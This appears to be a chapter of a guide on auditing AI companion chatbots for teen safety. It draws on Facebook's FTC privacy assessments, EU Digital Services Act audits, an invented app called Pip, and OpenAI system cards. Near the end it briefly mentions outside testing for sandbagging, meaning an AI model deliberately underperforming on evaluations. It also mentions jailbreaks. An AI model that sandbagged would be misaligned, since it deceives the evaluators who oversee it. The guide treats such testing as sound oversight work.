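A control can fail because it is badly designed or because nobody follows it. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) gives the example of a policy requiring strong passwords. Reading the policy shows only that the rule exists. An auditor can find out whether the system enforces it by trying to set up an account with a weak password. Adam's Law requires the auditor to check both, by reporting whether the operator has "established and adhered to" its policies.

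To judge a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would prevent the harm if everyone followed it perfectly. The evidence is the written procedure, the staffing plan and one case traced from start to finish. Suppose the system flags 300 conversations a night and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each (the numbers in this section's examples are invented). That makes 50 hours of work, but four reviewers on eight-hour shifts can do only 32. The auditor can establish without opening any cases that the reviewers can't keep up, however hard they work.

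To show that a control operates, the auditor needs evidence from the whole audit period, because a manager's demonstration proves only that it worked once. This evidence includes dated records, a random sample of cases and, where possible, the results of repeating the control. One record may contradict another, as when the rota lists enough reviewers for every weekend but the payroll shows that half of those shifts were empty.

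It makes sense to check the design of the controls first. If the reviewers' form has no question about self-harm, even a hundred correctly completed forms show very little about how the company handles that risk.

### From the risk assessment to the launch

The auditor should start from a list of releases and check that each one has a risk assessment. Starting from the operator's folder of assessments would miss any release that was never assessed. The best list comes from the software that releases new versions to users, because it records the times automatically.

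The auditor should next check when the assessment was approved. An assessment approved at 6 p.m. on March 2 for a release at 9 a.m. on March 3 meets the deadline in Adam's Law, but it can hardly have influenced the product. The auditor should also check the document's version history, since someone could have backdated the cover, and look for something the assessment changed, such as a stricter filter or a postponed feature.

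A 2019 order against Facebook from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, is a useful model. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and to record whether it approved the product, rejected it or attached conditions. For riskier products, including those directed at minors, Facebook must also list the safeguards it knew about but didn't adopt, and give its reasons. With such a list, an auditor of a companion app could compare the operator's stated reason for rejecting a limit on late-night use with emails from the same week.

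Someone must also have had the power to block a launch. An organization chart may give the head of safety a veto, but the auditor can tell only from the records whether it works in practice. The auditor should ask for every launch in the past two years that someone delayed or stopped on safety grounds, and for every objection that was overruled. If the safety team approved all 60 launches it reviewed, either the products were unusually good or people had learned not to object. Where the team approved a launch on conditions, the auditor checks that the operator met them before the release. The auditor should also find out whether the reviewers' bonuses depend on launch dates.

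Many changes to a chatbot never count as launches, such as an edit to its hidden instructions or a supplier's update to the model. The auditor can compare the operator's list of approved changes with the change history in its software. Any change that appears only in the history bypassed the approval process. The auditor should also sample the changes that the operator labeled minor, because under Adam's Law changes with that label can be exempt from a risk assessment.

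### Complaints, reports and alerts

Staff often leave warnings in bug trackers and chat channels instead of using the official complaints line, so the auditor has to search those too. Each serious warning should lead to a decision by someone with authority. The process worked if a manager considered the warning and rejected it for a stated reason, but an unanswered warning is an audit finding even if it was mistaken.

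To test how the operator handles user reports, the auditor can submit a few under ordinary names and time the response. Most should describe less urgent problems, such as a flirtatious reply, because a fake suicide report takes a reviewer away from real teenagers. The auditor can also pick ten incidents from lawsuits and newspapers and look for them in the operator's files, which takes even less effort. If the operator has no record of a case that made the news, its reporting system has a serious gap.

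A crisis alert passes through several hands, and each step should leave a record.

| Step | Record to request | Fault it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The classifier's score and the time | Clear disclosures that score just below the threshold |
| Queue | Time of entry and priority | Urgent cases waiting behind trivial ones |
| Review | Time opened, decision and reason | Decisions made in five seconds near the end of a shift |
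| Sending | The address or phone number used | Alerts going to a number the parent gave up last year |
| Delivery | Confirmation from the phone or email company | Messages logged as "sent" that never arrived |
| Notice to the child | The text that the child saw | No notice, although Adam's Law requires one when the operator alerts a parent |

A mean or median response time can hide long delays. Suppose 90 alerts take ten minutes each and ten take nine hours each. The median is ten minutes and the mean is 63 minutes, but ten families waited nine hours. The auditor should report the share of responses that met the time limit, describe the slowest cases, and give separate figures for nights and weekends.

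Adam's Law requires operators to keep some conversations that the auditor can use. According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of them. The rule doesn't mention the reviewers' logs, so the audit contract should require the operator to keep those as well.

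Last, the auditor should check that fixes worked, because "closed" in a bug tracker may mean only that an engineer wrote some code. The auditor should trace each serious incident to its cause, the fix, the date the fix reached users and the test that showed it worked, then search later files for the same failure. Facebook's 2019 order requires a report within 30 days on each incident in which an app developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, and an update every 30 days until the investigation and repairs are complete. When a chatbot encourages suicide, one affected user should be enough to require a report.

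### What to ask the staff

The auditor should choose whom to interview, and should include contractors and people on the night shift. A manager can explain the procedure, but a night reviewer can say what happened last Saturday. Questions about particular events work better than questions about policy:

- Which recent launch worried you most, and whom did you tell?
- Can you show me the last case you closed and what you looked at?
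- What do you do when the queue gets too long?
- Which rule do people here skip when they are busy?
- Has anyone asked you to change or drop a report?
- Which records should I have asked for?

No manager should be in the room during the interviews, and the auditor's notes should not link names to answers. The auditor then checks the answers against the records. For example, if two reviewers say that the queue doubled in August, the auditor looks in the logs to see whether it did.

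People outside the safety team may know about problems that the safety team has missed. In its complaint against Facebook, the SEC (2019) alleged that in September 2015, staff in the political advertising group asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. An auditor who interviewed only the privacy team might never have heard about that request.

### Protecting private conversations

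The auditor can do most of these checks without reading a teenager's messages. Times, decisions and delivery confirmations are enough to show that an alert was late. The auditor can therefore start with a log that leaves out message text and replaces names with random codes, and open a conversation only when the question depends on its content, such as whether a reviewer was right to dismiss an alert.

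When clinicians have to read conversations, they should use a computer on the operator's premises that records each file opened and prevents copying. The operator may black out names and schools, but it may not replace a sampled file with a less sensitive one, because the sample would no longer be random. The auditor and operator should agree in advance that if a child still seems to be in danger, the reader will pass the case to the crisis team at once, without waiting for the report.

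### How many files to read

An operator may have thousands of incident files, so the auditor reads a random sample. Suppose 5% of the files are faulty because staff responded late, wrongly or not at all. By the same formula as for test cases, the chance that 59 randomly drawn files are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. If the auditor finds no faults in 59 files, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the files are faulty. If the operator has 20,000 files, almost 1,000 could still be faulty.

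A single faulty file among the 59 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. The auditor would have needed a sample of 93 to support the 5% claim with one fault. It can't just read another 34 files after finding the fault, because that gives a bad operator a second chance to pass. If exactly 5% of the files were faulty, the operator would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The auditor should therefore set the sample size and the permitted number of faults before opening the first file.

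One faulty file in a sample doesn't prove that the operator is careless. Even if only 1% of files are faulty, a sample of 59 will contain at least one about 45% of the time. The cause of a fault is usually more informative than the number of faults. If a case waited from Friday to Monday because nobody was on duty, every weekend file is suspect, and the auditor should draw a separate sample of those. Small groups of users also need their own samples. If 2% of the files are in Spanish, there is a 30% chance that a random sample of 59 will include none.

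This arithmetic does not apply to files that the operator picked. If 200 of 1,000 files are faulty, a random sample of 59 would contain no faulty files less than once in 500,000 attempts, but an operator could always pick 59 of the 800 sound ones.

The auditor should get the full list of case files, look for gaps in the case numbers, and draw the sample itself. The operator should have hours rather than weeks to produce the files, so that nobody has time to tidy them. A missing file should count as faulty, because otherwise the operator could easily pass by losing bad files. The auditor should also draw a separate sample of unflagged conversations.

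### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order, which the Department of Justice (2019) attached to a later complaint, required the company to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it regularly for 20 years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the world's largest accounting firms, to do the assessments.

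In the letter that accompanied PwC's first assessment, Facebook (2013) described a team of 13 that spent 15 weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC questioned staff, observed procedures and inspected documents. But it was examining "Management's Assertion", a statement in which Facebook described its own program, against criteria that Facebook's managers had also written. Gray warns that such an assessment can become circular, and quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC tested whether the controls operated, and relied on Facebook mainly for the choice of what to test.

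PwC also left out companies that Facebook had bought but that still operated independently. Emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show that FTC staff questioned how the 2015 and 2017 assessments dealt with acquisitions. PwC addressed its explanations to Facebook, its client, which passed them on to the FTC.

The controls on outside apps show how much this approach could miss. Facebook's program included monitoring to detect apps that misused data, for instance by looking for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. According to the Justice Department's complaint, Facebook checked that the link worked but didn't review the policy behind it. It generally gave developers access to data without screening them. When developers broke the rules, the penalty depended partly on how much money they brought in, and Facebook didn't tell its assessor this. (Facebook settled without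 admitting or denying the allegations.)

The link checker could have worked perfectly without protecting anyone. PwC might have learned more by registering an app, requesting data the app didn't need and seeing whether anyone objected. It might also have exposed the favoritism by taking a random sample of rule violations and sorting them by how much each developer spent on advertising.

The most damaging misuse happened while these assessments were under way. In 2014 a researcher paid about 270,000 people to install a personality quiz app that also collected data about their friends. The SEC alleged that between the summer of 2014 and May 2015 the researcher gave Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million Americans, in breach of Facebook's rules. The transfers spanned two assessment periods, one ending on February 11, 2015, and the other starting the next day. Facebook learned of them in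 December 2015, and more than 30 employees eventually knew, including senior managers in its legal and privacy groups.

PwC's 2017 report covered the two years to February 11, 2017, which included the last transfers and Facebook's discovery of them. It concluded that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quoted the opinion as "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", so it may have been accurate about the controls that Facebook had listed. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reported that this was PwC's third favorable verdict, but that the first report had contained a caveat about phone makers' access to data, so the FTC had at least one warning from the assessor.

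In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order. According to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), the FTC's chairman later wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors who were "insufficiently rigorous", in this case and others, by not approving them again.

| Subject | 2012 order | 2019 order |
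|---|---|---|
| Management's statements | No limit on relying on them | No finding may rest primarily on them, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect |
| Evidence | Generally accepted professional procedures | The assessor must also identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews it used and explain why they are sufficient |
| Result | Certify that the controls are effective | Assess each part of the program and identify gaps and weaknesses |
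| Facebook's duty to the assessor | None stated | Disclose all material facts and misrepresent none |
| Reports | The first goes to the FTC, later ones only on request | Every report goes to the FTC |
| Access to the board | None | Quarterly meetings with independent directors, partly without management |

Facebook still selects the assessor, though the FTC must approve the choice, as it did before. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's account of the first report under the new order, said the agreement had improved nearly every aspect of the company's privacy work. But in 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions, partly because the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the program. The company contested the restrictions. Unlike PwC's favorable opinions, the new assessor's findings gave the FTC grounds to act.

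Adam's Law has no rule against relying on management's statements, so an auditor could repeat PwC's approach and still comply. The audit contract should include the 2019 order's rules on evidence and disclosure, and the auditor should write its own list of controls to test before reading the operator's list.

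## Writing the auditor's report and opinion

An auditor can do careful work and still mislead readers by describing the results badly. Even if PwC's 2017 opinion on Facebook was accurate, a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Facebook was protecting people's data.

### The parts of the report

Many readers will stop after the first page, so the opinion belongs there, although the auditor writes it last.

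| Part | What it contains | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The conclusion on each criterion and on the whole, with the level of assurance | The operator supplies its own summary |
| Criteria | The exact wording, the pass mark and who set them | "Met" could mean almost anything |
| Version and dates | The model, settings, interfaces and languages, with the first and last day of testing | The operator uses an old result to advertise a new product |
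| Access obtained | What the auditor asked to see and what it got | Readers can't tell what the auditor checked from what it was told |
| Methods | The number of cases, who drew the sample and who graded the replies | Nobody can repeat the work |
| Findings | Each result, with its evidence and criterion | The operator doesn't know what to fix |
| Seriousness | A grade for each failure, with reasons | A misfiled form counts as much as a missed suicide threat |
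| Scope limitations | What the auditor left out or couldn't examine, and why | Readers assume that anything not mentioned was fine |
| Conflicts of interest | Fees, other services, shares, donations and past jobs | Readers can't judge how independent the auditor was |
| Management's reply | The operator's answer to each finding | Readers don't know whether anyone disputes the facts |
| Signature | The lead auditor's name and the date | No individual answers for the result |

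The operator's reply should stay separate from the auditor's findings. If the operator shows that a fact is wrong, the auditor corrects it before publication. The auditor prints objections that concern only wording below the finding and leaves the finding unchanged.

The report should also include the contract between the operator and the auditor, as European law requires for audits of very large platforms. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel used Meta's contract with the accounting firm EY to explain why the criteria in EY's audit report on Facebook were so thin. Under the contract, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*).

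### The same finding written twice

Suppose an auditor tests Pip, an invented companion app, and finds that it often fails to give suicidal teenagers a crisis line. A weak report might put it like this:

> The chatbot generally directs users in distress to appropriate resources. We found some room for improvement in longer conversations. Management is aware of this and is working to address it.

All three sentences could be true, but they don't tell the reader how often Pip failed, how much that matters or when anyone will fix it. A better version would be:

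> **Finding 3 (critical): Pip does not meet Criterion 3.** The criterion requires Pip to give a crisis line that works in the user's country in at least 95% of conversations in which a teenager describes a plan to self-harm. Pip did so in 430 of 500 test conversations (86%; 95% confidence interval 83% to 89%). It passed 238 of the 250 in which the plan came up early, but only 192 of the 250 in which it came up after 40 messages. We tested version 4.2 in typed English chat from March 6 to 24, 2028, using ordinary accounts that the operator could not identify, and two clinicians graded every reply. Pip fell short because it drops the oldest text from long conversations, including its own instruction about crisis lines. An engineer reported this on January 12, but nobody was assigned to fix it. We recommend that the operator keep the instruction in place throughout every conversation by April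 30, after which we will retest with cases we have not used before. The operator accepts the finding and says it will meet the deadline.

An engineer could start work from the second version, and another tester could try to prove it wrong. The auditor should name a cause only if there is evidence for it, such as the engineer's report here. Otherwise "cause unknown" is better than a guess, which may lead the operator to fix the wrong thing.

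### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a positive statement, such as "Pip met the criterion." The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets the rules for platform audits, defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level.

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviewing people and reviewing documents, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a breach. A parent might not notice the difference, but it can be large, because an auditor who tests only a few conversations can easily miss an occasional failure.

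The level of assurance describes how strong the auditor's evidence is, not how safe the product is. An auditor can have reasonable assurance that an app is unsafe, and auditors must report a serious failure even if they find it during a limited review. One report can contain conclusions at both levels, as long as it labels the level of each.

### When a failure changes the opinion

Accountants call an error material if it could change what a reader of the accounts decides. To set a threshold, they often start with a percentage of profit, but choosing the percentage takes judgment. Arthur Andersen accepted $51 million of errors at Enron as immaterial. The Delegated Regulation requires platform auditors to state a materiality threshold for each legal duty, in numbers or in words, and to consider whether small faults add up to a large one.

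For a chatbot, the auditor should ask how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how many users face it and whether they could notice it themselves. A workable scale has three grades:

| Grade | Example | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Pip misses the pass mark for giving suicidal teenagers a crisis line | Negative overall, whatever the other results |
| Major | The one-hour limit fails on one brand of phone for three months | Negative on that criterion, and the overall opinion names it as an exception |
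| Minor | Three of 60 reviewers' training records are missing | A comment, unless similar faults keep turning up |

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. If a problem is confined to one area, they give a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for that problem. If it undermines the accounts as a whole, they give an "adverse" opinion. Similarly, a safety auditor can approve an app except for its faulty time limit, but should not call an app safe for teenagers if it is unsafe for those who are suicidal.

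The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to document a breach even if it lasted for only part of the audit period. Fixing a breach before the audit ends doesn't make it minor, because users were exposed to it in the meantime and the fault can come back.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest set of published audits that a chatbot audit might resemble. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as writing clear terms of service and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

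Article 37 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, contains the independence rules. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same company under the act for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven expertise and objectivity.

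Under the Delegated Regulation, the ban on auditors providing other services to the company is broad enough to cover training, advice on internal controls and even one-off tests of content moderation. A firm that audits the company's accounts may still do the DSA audit. The company may not influence the auditor's methods, and it must give the auditor access to data, test environments, staff and premises.

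These rules are stricter than California's on side services. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and is responsible for checking that the auditor is independent. Ten years is also a long time to keep a client. Each audit includes a check on whether the previous year's audit followed the rules, so an auditor who stays on has to assess its own earlier work. The auditor only has to explain how it remained objective.

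The auditor gives one of three grades for each duty and for the company as a whole. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" is also a pass, with suggestions or with remarks on the company's own benchmarks. "Negative" means the company did not comply, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

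### What the audits concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these companies, but its counts are easy to check against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
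| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms look terrible on overall grades but fairly good on individual duties, partly because of how the grades work. When one failed duty is enough for a negative opinion and the list of duties is long, almost every platform fails, and the overall grade doesn't distinguish a platform that sends a notice late from one that endangers children. The duty with the most negative conclusions in 2025 was to notify people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and tell them how to challenge those decisions. Auditors found a breach of this duty in 43% of the reports.

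Some auditors have responded by adding grades. The 2025 audit of Google's app store (Google, 2025) has a "negative – except for" category for partial compliance, and another for partial compliance that the company has since corrected. These categories are more informative than a plain "negative", but they don't show how much harm a breach could do.

The percentages for single duties can also mislead. They exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, including some of the most disputed ones. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025, but its auditor graded whole articles of the law rather than single duties. KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

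Auditors also treated open European Commission investigations differently. According to KPMG, X had no negative conclusion on any duty in 2025, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram cited the open investigations into those platforms as a reason to give no overall opinion.

The third round is still coming out. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their child protections with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. This gives auditors a standard that the companies didn't write.

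### How the companies answered

A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion must adopt an audit implementation report within one month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, and it later publishes that report. The company must use the report either to say how it will carry out the recommendations or to justify its refusal and say what it will do instead.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the 2024 round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X had claimed, for instance, that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but it never produced the document. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was investigating X, might reach a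 different view.

X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The negative conclusions on risk therefore disappeared from X's 2025 audit, even though X had rejected the recommendations. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the sequence is what one would expect from an operator looking for a lenient auditor.

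Pornhub has also resisted its auditor. Scott and Jahangir report that it again refused in 2026 to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people toward less safe sites. FTI, which audits Pornhub too, rejected the argument and found the company in breach of its duty to protect minors for the second year in a row. The report is a good example because readers can see the demand, the objection and the auditor's answer.

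### What researchers criticize

The most serious criticism is that auditors avoid judging compliance with the duties that regulators are investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook in 2024, including those on protecting minors and assessing systemic risks, reasoning that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends giving no conclusion in many such cases, and Albert suspects that the firms are worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

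Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding an opinion because the Commission is investigating, and the argument for doing so is weak in any case. EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully, so nobody had refused EY evidence. An auditor can state what its own evidence shows and mention the investigation alongside it, as FTI did in its audit of X while a Commission investigation was under way.

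Another problem is that auditors let companies define the pass mark. In the Facebook audit, EY's criteria were the text of the law plus "management's definition" of vague words. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints, for example, as within 72 hours. The law is partly responsible, because the Delegated Regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. But it also lets them comment on those benchmarks, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's inadequate. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) even begins with management's own list of the duties it believed it had met, much like PwC's assessments of Facebook.

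Auditors also did little testing of their own. EY reported checking that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints by inspecting "a submission", but didn't say whether it had tried different kinds of complaint or account. Most auditors checked that the company had a procedure for assessing systemic risks, but not whether it had found the right ones. In its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms. The same exclusion in an audit of an AI product would leave out most of what the public wants to know about.

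The critics mostly read the published reports, and the auditors may have done more than they described. If so, the reports are flawed, because a reader can't rely on a test that the auditor didn't mention.

### ChatGPT's first European audit

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Under the Delegated Regulation, the first audit period starts then, and the auditor must finish its report within a year. OpenAI must then publish the report within three months, so it should appear by about April 2028, well before the first deadline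 under Adam's Law.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If the chat function doesn't count, the auditor could give ChatGPT a positive opinion without examining how it talks to a suicidal teenager. The audit report should state on its first page whether ordinary chat was included.

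### Four criteria and one opinion

The auditor of Pip had four criteria, all for accounts of users aged 13 to 17:

| Criterion | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sessions end after one hour | 200 of 200 sessions did | Met |
| 2. No sexual role-play | None in 500 attempts | Met |
| 3. A working crisis line in at least 95% of conversations about a plan to self-harm | 430 of 500 (86%) | Not met; critical |
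| 4. At least 95% of parental alerts arrive within 60 minutes | The operator refused access to its alert logs | No conclusion |

The operator would like the report to say "compliant overall" and can cite an average score in support. Pip scored 100%, 100% and 86% on the three criteria that the auditor could test, an average of 95.3%, which is above the 95% pass mark. But in that average, the timer's reliability offsets 70 conversations in which a suicidal teenager got no working crisis line. The average also leaves out the fourth criterion, so the operator's refusal to provide the logs did not lower its score. If the logs had shown a 76% success rate, including it would have reduced the average to 90.5%.

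The auditor should therefore ignore the average and start with the worst result. Criterion 3 concerns a possible death, and even the top of the confidence interval, 89%, is below the pass mark. That failure is critical, so the overall opinion is negative. The opinion would also be negative under the DSA's rule, which requires only one negative conclusion.

Criterion 4 can't improve the opinion, but the report should still cover it. The auditor should write that it reached no conclusion on this criterion because the operator refused to provide the logs, and that it gives the operator no credit for its alerts. The auditor doesn't know enough to write "not met", and leaving the criterion out would suggest that there was nothing to report.

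If Pip had met criterion 3, the result would have depended on the refusal. With three criteria met and one untested, a positive opinion would be wrong because it would cover alerts that nobody had checked. In a DSA audit, the opinion would probably still be negative, because the act requires companies to cooperate and the auditor must grade that duty too. A private contract can have the same effect by making full access a fifth criterion.

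The opinion on the first page could then read:

> **Our opinion is negative.** Pip version 4.2 did not reliably give a crisis line to teenagers who described a plan to self-harm. It failed in 70 of 500 test conversations between March 6 and 24, 2028. Pip met our criteria on session limits and sexual role-play. We have reasonable assurance of these three conclusions. We could not check whether alerts reach parents in time, because the operator refused to show us its records. This audit therefore gives parents no basis for relying on those alerts.

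## Publishing a safety report and judging one

The auditor's opinion on Pip covers one version of the app in one month. Between audits, parents depend mostly on what the operator publishes. A public safety report can keep them informed, but only if the operator includes unfavorable results.

### What to put in the report

Suppose Pip's operator publishes a safety report in September 2028, six months after the audit. (The figures are again invented.)

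| Part | What the operator might write |
|---|---|
| Intended users | "Pip is for people aged 13 and over. About 30% of accounts belong to teenagers. We did not design it for therapy, but 4% of conversations in a June sample were about mental health." |
| Known risks | "Some teenagers use Pip instead of seeing friends. In the last week of May, 2% of teenage accounts were active after midnight on at least three school nights." |
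| Tests | "Pip gave a working crisis line in 470 of 500 conversations about a plan to self-harm (94%). Our target is 95%, so it failed. We tested only typed English." |
| Safeguards and their limits | "We can alert parents only if they have linked their account. Two-thirds of teenage accounts have no linked parent." |
| Incidents | "From January to June, users had 40 million conversations and reported 212 replies that encouraged self-harm. Our reviewers confirmed 61." |
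| Changes since the last report | "Version 4.5 keeps its crisis instruction in long conversations. We dropped our flattery test because the graders disagreed too often, and will replace it by March." |
| Outside findings | "Our auditor's opinion in March was negative, and we had refused it access to our alert logs. It has them now." |
| What we withheld | "We left out the rules of our self-harm filter because they would help people evade it. The auditor has read them." |

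A safety report should give both the number of incidents and the rate per million conversations. Pip had 61 confirmed incidents in 40 million conversations, or about 1.5 per million. If use doubled and the count rose to 90, the rate would fall to 1.1 per million even though more people had received a harmful reply. Both numbers also depend on how easily users can find the "report" button.

The operator should list the tests it has dropped, because otherwise it could improve its results by no longer publishing the bad ones.

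### Parents, researchers and regulators

A parent needs one page that explains what the product does by default, when it would alert them and which dangers the safeguards miss. A researcher who wants to repeat a test needs the exact model version, the grading instructions, at least a sample of the prompts and the result for each case. A regulator needs the same figures from every company in the same units, as well as material that should stay private, such as individual incident files.

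No single document can do all of this, so the operator can publish a short summary, a technical report and a data file, and give the regulator the rest. The summary will have the most readers and is the easiest part to make too vague. For example, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently" for users under 18. Parents can understand that, but they can't tell from it whether the model now keeps to the boundaries 80% or 99% of the time.

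### One system card, section by section

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for Sol and Luna, two models that became ChatGPT's defaults on August 6, 2026. It was OpenAI's first system card with separate scores for under-18s, and it appeared 12 days before ChatGPT for Teens launched. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

The release came in the middle of the Youth AI Safety Institute's first round of tests, so the institute's "before" results probably came from two different models. OpenAI made the right choice for a consumer product by running its own safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model does the least reasoning before it answers. It says it did so because most people use the model that way.

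**Training data.** OpenAI names only broad sources, such as public web pages, business partners and users.

OpenAI based its disallowed-content tests on difficult conversations from real use. The score is the share of replies that don't break its content policies. Sol scored 93.4% on self-harm, about the same as the previous model. Its score on sexual content was 91.4%, down from the previous model's 97.0%. OpenAI said a separate filter is meant to stop graphic material from reaching users, but it ran the tests without such filters. The results therefore show how the model behaves alone, and readers have to trust OpenAI about how the product behaves.

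**Users under 18.** These scores come from some of the hardest cases.

| Category | Previous model | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

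OpenAI doesn't give sample sizes for these tests, but a reader can estimate one. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from the previous models, yet the eating disorder score rose by 17 points. A rise that large would fall short of significance only with about 50 independent cases or fewer per model. With 50 cases, Sol's true score could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. Alternatively, OpenAI's statement about significance may be a mistake, since the same passage mentions "gains". Either way, nearly one in five of Sol's replies in the eating disorder test broke OpenAI's own rules for teenagers.

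**Long conversations about mental health.** In these tests, a simulated user in distress adapts to the chatbot's replies. Sol scored 98.1% on mental health, 96.1% on emotional reliance and 90.1% on self-harm. The previous model had scored 96.7% on self-harm, so the share of bad replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this decline and calling it statistically significant. It also said that experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, but it published no figures from them.

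The score counts individual replies, so a reader can't tell how many conversations contained a bad one. Suppose each conversation had 20 replies. About 10% of conversations would contain a bad reply if the bad replies all came from the same few conversations, and 88% would if they were scattered at random.

OpenAI also covers jailbreaks (messages designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), medical questions and factual errors. The longest part of its report, at least 14 pages, is about biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Under-18s and the long mental health conversations get about three pages.

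The contents list of the August card names no outside testers. The July card for the same family of models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), names some, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the models' alignment and safeguards, and Apollo Research, which tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Both organizations also tested alignment for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of the outside evaluations listed in July concerned mental health or minors. OpenAI does take outside advice on these subjects, though this is not independent testing. More than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

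Readers of the August card can't check the prompts, the accuracy of the grading, the effect of the filters or how many children the age estimate misses. Outside tests can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI reported 98.7% for Sol on teenagers and self-harm, while the Youth AI Safety Institute found a crisis resource in only 88% of ChatGPT's replies on suicide and self-harm. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI counted replies that broke a rule, and a kind reply with no hotline could pass that test but fail the institute's.

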